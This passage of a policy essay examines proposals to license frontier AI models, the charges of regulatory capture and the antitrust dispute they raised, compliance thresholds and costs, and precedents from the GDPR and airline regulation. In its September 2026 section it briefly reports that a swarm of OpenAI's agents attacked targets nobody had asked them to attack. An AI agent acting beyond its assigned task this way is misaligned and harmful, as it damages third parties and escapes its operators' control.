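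These figures show which channels experts noticed, not how much any channel changed a law, and experts may notice lobbying more easily than a quiet exchange of technical advice. The study predates the companies' detailed proposals of 2026, but its list of channels is still useful for reading them. Several of those proposals would give the companies a part in writing tests or paying for them.

### The proposals of summer 2026

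In June and July 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each backed outside review of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that during the same weeks the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models, once with Anthropic's and once with OpenAI's. By July, the companies' alternative to a written review procedure was improvised government decisions, so a company might prefer the procedure even if it had no interest in keeping out competitors.

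OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asked Congress to give permanent status and funding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body already testing models by agreement with developers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded, and large ones would also hire an independent auditor every year. These rules would override state laws on the same risks.

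Amodei went further on 10 June. He modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that might speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei said the evidence had changed his view. Anthropic had supported only transparency laws while the dangers were uncertain, and he now thought they had arrived. The company promised substantial money to promote the plan.

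Altman's own proposal appeared in the Financial Times in early July. According to Axios, he wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under federal oversight. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, any frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass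 them before it could be deployed in the American market. Models behind the frontier would be exempt.

| Proposal | Who decides on release | When review becomes mandatory | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (2 June) | The developer, after a federal evaluation | Once CAISI has the expertise and capacity | Taxpayers fund CAISI; large developers hire auditors |
| Amodei's agency (10 June) | The government, using third-party tests | From the start | Not specified |
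| Altman's forum (early July) | An international forum certifies companies and countries | Not reported by Axios | Not reported by Axios |
| Hassabis's standards body (14 July) | The body itself, under federal oversight | After a voluntary period, once the tests have proved reliable | Mostly the industry |

OpenAI's blueprint stops short of licensing because a developer would have to wait for an evaluation but would not need anyone's consent. Amodei's agency would in effect issue deployment licences, and Hassabis's body would do so after its voluntary period. Axios presented these proposals as a convergence on bodies that could limit access to dangerous models, but that description does not fit OpenAI's blueprint.

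In the earlier worked example, the licence kept the smaller developer out. If the authority cannot refuse a licence, as in OpenAI's design, and nothing else changes, that developer can expect a profit of about 3.7 million dollars and enters. The larger developer also gains about 124 million dollars. So a company might propose a review without a veto for selfish reasons, and newcomers might still be better off than under a full licence. But the public would lose the power to stop a dangerous release, which is the main reason to have a licence.

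Under Hassabis's plan, the companies under review would provide most of the body's money, and it would at first consult them when designing its tests. He expected it to develop independent tests later, partly because a developer can train a model to do well on a test it knows. Until then, a newcomer would face tests that its established rivals had helped to design. Hassabis also thought that the label "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. Any organisation whose model met the benchmarks could earn it, so it might help an unknown company win customers.

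### The charge of capture and the companies' replies

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying to capture the regulation of AI. He argued that if their warnings led governments to regulate open models out of existence, a few companies in California and China would control the systems through which people get their information, with serious consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed and that governments needed to start discussing how to regulate superintelligent AI before it arrived.

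Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, so it had more to lose than its rivals from a rule against doing so. But LeCun's argument doesn't depend on his employer's interests. Developers can't recall weights once they publish them, so an authority that required them to be able to withdraw a model would exclude open models, even if open-source representatives sat on its board, as Hassabis suggests.

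In August 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, attacked the agency Amodei wants as a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). A DMV, or department of motor vehicles, is the state office where Americans get driving licences, and it is notorious for queues. Sacks predicted that models would wait a long time for testing while China's developers, under no such constraint, moved ahead. He also accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. He argued that AI is too powerful to centralise, and said that Amodei opposes distributing it for the same reason.

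Sacks has his own interests in the debate, since he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups, and helped make the deregulatory policy he was defending. But his point about queues agrees with the economics, because delay harms a frontier developer far more than paperwork does. It fits less well with his accusation of regulatory capture, because a queue for frontier models would hold up Anthropic's own products first. Both complaints can be right only if the wait hurts challengers more than Anthropic, for instance because Anthropic already sells approved models and a challenger has none.

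Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to cutting-edge models. He also wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. He thought that whether a rule leads to capture or checks corporate power depends on what it contains, so treating all regulation as one or the other is too simple.

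The exemptions are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork, but a weaker one for a company that outgrows them and becomes a direct rival. Much also depends on whether legislators keep the exemptions, which Anthropic can't guarantee.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defended regulation by comparing AI with restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, which probably limit the number somewhat and are easier for large chains to follow. He thought the public was plainly better off with the rules. The comparison shows that licensing and competition can coexist in a business that is cheap to enter, but it is less reassuring about a market with few competitors, where losing a single entrant could make a large difference.

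Other critics want more regulation but distrust the companies' versions of it. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, believed that Amodei's concern was genuine. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) he argued that Anthropic supports only rules that give it an advantage, such as requiring every developer to do the testing and auditing it already does. If he is right, the rules would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more, which is the condition Salop and Scheffman identified for profiting from a costly rule. Those rivals would include OpenAI and Google as well as start-ups. Karpf noted that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public, and he judged that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

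### From federal oversight to an industry body

The companies' requests changed again in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, which Anthropic committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported a slowdown.

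Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics can read this as a promise to keep the current ranking. It can also mean only that no company would have to fall behind its rivals for being careful. The risk of falling behind is a real obstacle to slowing down alone. The effect on newcomers depends on who the limits cover. If the leaders slow down and others don't, the others catch up. The leaders therefore have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want the limits to cover everyone who approaches the frontier.

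On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed further details from The Information, a technology publication. The companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies went ahead with a plan that didn't include federal oversight.

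Such a body could not make it unlawful to release a model, so it would not be a licensing authority. It could still control access to the market if large customers or insurers required its approval. Leland's warning about professions that set their own standards would then apply, and no public official could correct a standard that was too high for newcomers or too low for safety. The companies preferred federal oversight to this arrangement, which is some evidence against the claim that they wanted to police themselves all along.

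Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. He told The Canadian Press, in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), that a small group of Silicon Valley companies should not be in charge of making AI safe. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and competes with all three founders of the planned body, so it would gain if it had a say in the body or if the plan failed. But competitors are also the most likely to be harmed by a biased standard and to notice the bias early.

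Karpf doubted that the evaluators could stay independent, and asked who would pay them and how much. If Anthropic's investors paid them as much as the company's staff, they would depend on the people they were checking. But they would eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earned a fifth as much as the staff they worked beside. Amodei had cited bank supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf answered that this arrangement works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thought the closer parallel was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on the energy company Enron.

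In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described it as a path towards self-regulation and largely a positive step. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary arrangements to mandates. In June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to refuse a release. The commitment moved the government closer to the companies' safety work but did not give it that power.

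### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Amodei acknowledged this in his September essay and asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

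This sequence is central to *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action that four consumers filed in California on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their case hardly depends on whether the concerns are sincere, since an agreement can be illegal even if its members believe it is necessary.

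Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that companies which lobby for regulation are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought everyone should be deeply suspicious when the same companies also want an antitrust exemption. Regulation would keep challengers out, and the exemption would let the incumbents stop competing with one another. Ferguson said that this was his personal opinion, and he named no company. He also had a political reason to doubt the companies' case, because he worked for an administration whose president had called warnings about AI "hoaxes", but the combination he described would be worrying regardless of who pointed it out.

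People often mean different things by an exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from July, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would protect developers who share information about threats. Telling a rival about a new kind of cyberattack restricts competition very little, far less than agreeing with that rival on how fast to improve products. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Law360, 2026) reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than the narrow waiver Amodei described.

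Some lawyers doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

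Another expert cited the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because it held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. On that reasoning, AI companies could not defend a slowdown in court by proving that it made the world safer, and would have to persuade Congress instead.

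One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance and so opposed an exemption. If a public rule limited each developer separately, the companies would not need an exemption because they would have nothing to agree on. But such a rule would require a regulator with power over their releases, and Ferguson suspects that the companies want such rules to keep challengers out.

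## What compliance costs and who would have to pay

The companies' main answer to Ferguson is that challengers would not need a licence until they were very large themselves. Altman and Amodei have both said that the rules should spare smaller developers. This answer works only if the law sets the threshold high enough and keeps it there, and if a company that reaches it can afford to comply. The European Union and three American states already have safety laws for large models. None of them makes a developer wait for permission, but a licensing law would need a test like theirs to decide who must apply.

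### Where the lines are

The EU's AI Act bases its duties only on the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and so poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by a Washington think tank, adds that lighter duties on documentation and copyright begin at 10²³ FLOP. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing a systemic risk.

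In the American state laws, the main duties also depend on a developer's revenue. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put these duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of frontier models operate in all three states.

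| Rule | Which models | Which companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the AI Office | Any | Law; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Law; signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Law; signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Law; signed July 2026, main duties from 2028 |
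| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research and development over $1 billion | Proposal |
| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier results on benchmarks | Any | Proposal |

The revenue tests differ more than the table shows. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the bill as amended before final passage) counts all revenue of the whole corporate group, so a start-up controlled by a large bank would lose its exemption. Amodei would count only revenue from AI, but he would also apply a test for research spending. That test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions and sells nothing, whereas the Illinois bill would exempt it from the main duties.

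Developers below Illinois's revenue threshold that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. These are small tasks for anyone who can pay for that much computation.

Hassabis's test has no fixed number, so it would not go out of date as computation got cheaper. But it would also apply to a newcomer that reached the frontier on a small budget, the kind of competitor that critics of licensing most want to protect.

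Safety concerns tend to push all these thresholds down. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. A bill in Michigan would cover models that cost as little as $5 million if the developer had spent $100 million on models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the aim was to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported cost of only $6 million. An early draft of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general report on dangers from smaller developers, though only the legislature could have extended the law to them. The reporting provision was later dropped. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces in carrying out SB 53.

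### How many developers are above them

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has identified 33 publicly known models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is the EU's threshold. They come from 12 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection and the oil company Aramco. The count is a minimum, because it ends in mid-2025 and excludes another 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out. Most of the 12 developers are very large companies, but Mistral and Inflection were young start-ups when they reached the threshold.

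Even then, a developer did not need a very large company's budget to reach that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Amodei put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. At the same cost per FLOP, a training run right at the threshold would have cost roughly $10 million, excluding staff and failed experiments.

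Counts of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP are much less reliable. In May 2026, CSIS found three in Epoch AI's data: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. On that count, the state laws would apply in full only to xAI and OpenAI. But Epoch AI's earlier list puts GPT-4.5 below the threshold, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and Claude Opus 4 above it, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. When Epoch AI infers computation from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move GPT-4.5 across the threshold. Developers know their own figures, but outsiders can't reliably tell which developers a law covers. The EU has a partial remedy, because *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

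The number of models above the compute thresholds should rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (roughly 10 to 80 across its scenarios) and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528). For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

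The number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models, since each developer usually trains several. If the ratio of models to developers in Epoch AI's list held, 103 to 306 models would mean about 40 to 110 developers. This is a crude estimate, and probably too high if the leaders release models faster than everyone else. Still, a licence tied to 10²⁵ FLOP alone would soon cover many companies that are not giants.

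A legislature could instead raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only about 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the computation in the largest training run, so a rule for that group would still cover few models. But the law would also exempt models it had regulated as dangerous a few years earlier, even though they could do as much harm as before.

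### Models or companies

A law can avoid some of this trouble by regulating companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The duties would then apply to everything risky the company does, including how it guards its secrets and vets its staff.

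One argument against compute thresholds is that training computation has become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, about two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, improved on earlier models largely through reinforcement learning and by using more computation to answer each question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

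The computation used to train a model had also become harder to count. Developers use models to generate training data, restart failed runs and apply new rounds of training to old models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of this computation should count, and point out that each state could answer differently. The Illinois act settles part of the question by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. But on one reading of the act, a start-up that heavily modifies someone else's published model could have to count the original training run as its own.

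Companies change more slowly than models, so a spending test should need fewer updates. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a high enough spending threshold would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards concentration that regulation can create. A developer might try to avoid the test by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

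Ball and Ramakrishnan have more difficulty with dangerous models behind the frontier. If many small developers could train a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, a rule for billion-dollar companies would miss them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. The reply that only the largest companies would need a licence has the same weakness. Exempting start-ups works only as long as models that are cheap to train are fairly harmless. Once those models become dangerous, the legislature has to either leave a serious danger outside the licence or extend it to small developers, and the entrenchment objection then applies in full.

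The state laws and Anthropic's proposal combine the two approaches: they cover a developer only if it meets both a model test and a company test. The company test is the main protection for newcomers, because without it falling computing costs would bring more of them under the law each year.

### Crossing the line

Suppose a developer with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP earns over $500 million for the first time in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, it becomes a "large frontier developer" at the start of 2029. It must then publish a safety framework on ten subjects, file a statement naming its main owners, and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. It must also pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. Starting ninety days later, it must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois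 Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this audit requirement as the main step beyond the laws of California and New York.

If meeting these requirements cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Few companies would stop growing to avoid it. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose revenue rises suddenly has some time to prepare.

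A licence would make the step larger. In the earlier worked example, delay and the risk of refusal reduced a model's value by a little under 10 per cent, or almost $50 million for a model worth $500 million. The newly covered company would also compete with rivals that had been through the process several times.

The step comes much earlier in the EU, where a developer with a $10 million training run can face the same four duties as Google. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a company with turnover of €50 million risks a fine of up to 30 per cent of its turnover, while Google risks up to 3 per cent. The Commission could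 fine a small company far less, but investors have to consider the maximum.

The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. Unlike an applicant for a licence, the developer can keep selling the model in the meantime.

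### What compliance might cost

Official cost estimates exist mainly for ordinary high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which adds up to about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost. Renda and colleagues estimated in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021) that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system. That is about 2 to 3 per cent of a €10 million training budget, but only 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of a €1 billion one.

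The duties on frontier developers are heavier, and neither the Illinois act nor the EU's law states their cost. The following shares are calculated from two invented figures for the yearly cost of testing, audits, security and staff, assuming the same cost for every developer.

| Yearly cost of compliance | Share of a $50 million budget | Share of a $500 million budget | Share of a $20 billion budget |
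|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| $20 million | 40% | 4% | 0.1% |

Even the smallest developer might be able to continue at the lower cost. The higher cost would almost certainly force it to stop, but probably not a developer ten times its size. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would remove most of the problem, if their budgets are roughly in line with their revenue.

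Security is probably the compliance cost that shrinks least for a small developer. Amodei wants frontier developers to protect their whole development environment against insiders and outsiders, and he lists well-resourced states among the likely attackers. The defenses needed to keep out a foreign intelligence service depend on that service's capabilities, regardless of the developer's revenue.

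Audits could also be expensive because few firms are likely to qualify as auditors at first, and large companies can book them early. The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to have experience with people who understand frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties, excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it can't find adequate experts or if its model is similar to one already considered safe. The second exemption is probably easier to use for a company that has an earlier model of its own for comparison.

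Illinois developers choose and pay their auditors, but may not make payment depend on the result. They also pay the state's own costs in "pro rata" shares, a term the engrossed text doesn't define. Dividing those costs by revenue would leave the leading companies paying nearly all of them, while dividing them equally would make the smallest covered company pay as much as the largest.

A leading company would do some safety work without the law, so the law costs it less than its total safety spending. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where bills close to industry practice passed and the most demanding ones failed. This supports part of Karpf's complaint that Anthropic backs rules it already follows. A newcomer that grew past $500 million in revenue would have to develop the safety practices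 the leaders already had, although it could copy their published frameworks.

The size of the penalties in Illinois also limits how much its law could deter companies. A large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while failing to file the disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. A company that cared only about money would not spend much more on complying than it expected to pay in penalties. Under licensing, it could not choose to pay penalties instead of complying, because the authority could stop the release.

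A full approval regime would require much more work than today's transparency laws, so the cost of those laws is a minimum for what licensing would cost. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed version based on how the United States certifies aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training, be monitored by the government during it, run a series of agreed experiments afterwards to show that the model met each requirement, and take on further duties after release. The paper lists regulatory overhead among the five main challenges for such a regime. It also predicts that the number of models will stay manageable because dangerous capabilities take large investments, which holds only while those capabilities remain expensive.

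### Conditions that open-weight developers cannot meet

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't meet some licence conditions, however much it spends. It can test the model, write a safety framework and hire an auditor. But it can't shut down other people's copies, check who is using them, watch for suspicious requests or stop someone from removing the safeguards. If a licence required any of these, the developer's chance of approval in the earlier entry condition would be zero, and it would stay out even if compliance cost nothing.

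Small differences in wording can decide whether a law permits open models. SB 1047 came close to ruling them out, because its original shutdown duty would have extended to derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions of a model. CSIS notes that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all left the duty out. Under the Illinois act, developers must also describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, so a company that intends to publish its model can still comply.

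In the EU, models released under a free licence may be exempt from some duties if they meet certain transparency conditions, according to the European Commission. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the EU presumes when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's list puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, both open-weight, above that threshold. As computation gets cheaper, smaller open developers will also train models that exceed it.

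A regulator could write a condition that open models can meet, for example by testing what a model can do after someone has stripped out its safeguards. An open model would pass unless it had dangerous knowledge, such as how to help make a biological weapon. A company selling that same dangerous model as an online service might still pass by filtering requests and banning suspicious users. This difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, so it is not evidence of capture, but the condition would still leave the most capable models to companies that keep their weights private.

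Some of the cost would fall on organisations that never apply for a licence. Universities and start-ups that adapt open models, as the hobbyists in Sernau's memo did with LLaMA, would lose their cheapest starting point if Meta or Nvidia could no longer publish those models. A revenue exemption would not prevent this, because both companies earn far too much to qualify.

### What happened under the GDPR

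The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the best-measured case of a digital rule with large fixed costs. Since 25 May 2018, it has required organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to document and protect that data. Economists could compare markets just before and after that date.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the largest ones, and a standard measure of concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. By the end of 2018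 the overall changes had disappeared, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

Smaller vendors lost business partly because their customers were cautious. A website that shares data with a careless vendor can get into trouble itself, so it has a reason to prefer a well-known one. Under a licensing law, buyers of AI might also prefer well-known developers, even if the law exempted small ones.

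The effect on apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model of the market, it also estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions and does not count the value of better privacy.

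Investors also reacted to the law. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of deals a week in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. The comparison accounts for changes that affected both places equally, but not for other changes that happened only in Europe at the same time. It also covers a short period, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

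The GDPR is an imperfect comparison because, unlike a licence, it doesn't require a company to get approval before launching an app. The studies leave out delay and the risk of refusal, which caused most of the harm to the larger developer in the worked example. The GDPR also applies to nearly every business that handles personal data in the EU, including app makers with one employee. Many apps earn so little that a modest cost is enough to shut them down, while a company near the AI frontier has already raised millions. The GDPR figures therefore probably overstate the effect of a licence on small developers below a high revenue threshold, but they could understate it for a company that has just crossed the threshold and has a single model awaiting approval.

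## Evidence from airlines, hospitals, professions and brokers

Airlines, hospitals, midwives and stockbrokers have all needed permission to start work, unlike companies under the GDPR, so their history is a closer guide to what a frontier AI licence would do.

Some authorities applied a need test, deciding whether the market required another supplier. They could refuse a competent applicant because existing companies already served the public well enough. Other authorities applied a safety test, deciding only whether the applicant could do the work without harming anyone. Any number of applicants can pass a safety test, so it holds newcomers back only through cost, delay and the risk of refusal.

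### Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938, an American airline needed a federal certificate to fly scheduled services between states. It had to show that it was fit, willing and able to fly them, which was mostly a test of competence, and that the public convenience and necessity required the service, which was a test of need. The Civil Aeronautics Board soon took over these decisions and, according to Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978*, also controlled fares, subsidies, mergers and whether an airline could stop flying a route.

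Wikipedia's *Trunk carrier* explains that the established airlines, which became known as trunk carriers, received their certificates between 1939 and 1941 by showing that they had flown scheduled services before the law passed. They did not have to prove that anyone needed them. Such an exemption for existing businesses is called grandfathering.

An airline that wanted a new route had to argue for it at a hearing, often against competitors. *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (Prettyman, 1946), a federal appeals court opinion, describes one such contest, in which four airlines applied to fly between Denver and Los Angeles. An examiner heard the applications together, took extensive testimony, and recommended giving the route to United and nothing to the others. An airline could not win the route just by showing that it could fly it safely, which all four might have been able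 to do.

By 1978, six of the 16 original trunk carriers had disappeared and the Board had allowed no new ones, according to FindLaw. A lack of demand can hardly explain this, since jets had replaced propeller aircraft and air travel had become a giant industry. The encyclopedia article *Civil Aeronautics Board* notes, however, that some airlines escaped most of the Board's regulation and that the Board exempted others. Newcomers could therefore start a smaller kind of airline, but they could not become trunk carriers.

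Economists compared fares to estimate what passengers lost under the Board's control. The Board had no power over flights within a single state. Pacific Southwest Airlines in California, and later Southwest Airlines in Texas, often charged around half as much as airlines under the Board's control did for trips of similar length. Both groups had to follow federal safety rules, so looser safety rules do not explain the gap. The main weakness of the comparison is that the intrastate airlines flew busy routes, often in good weather, while the trunk carriers also had to serve small cities where planes flew half empty.

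President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978 (Keller, 2018, *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*). The Act phased out the need test but still required airlines to meet federal safety requirements. Many new airlines started and inflation-adjusted fares fell, although fares had also been falling before 1978 as aircraft improved. Most of the new airlines later failed or merged, and today four companies carry most domestic passengers. The need test had kept companies out, but removing it did not produce many lasting competitors, because large airlines have an advantage over small ones. The same would probably be true at the AI frontier.

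### Hospitals that had to prove a need

Certificate-of-need laws apply a similar test to health care. Before investing in an expensive new service, a hospital must persuade the state that patients need it, and in many states hospitals that already offer the service can contest the application. States adopted these laws in the 1970s, with federal encouragement, because they feared that competing hospitals would buy too much costly equipment.

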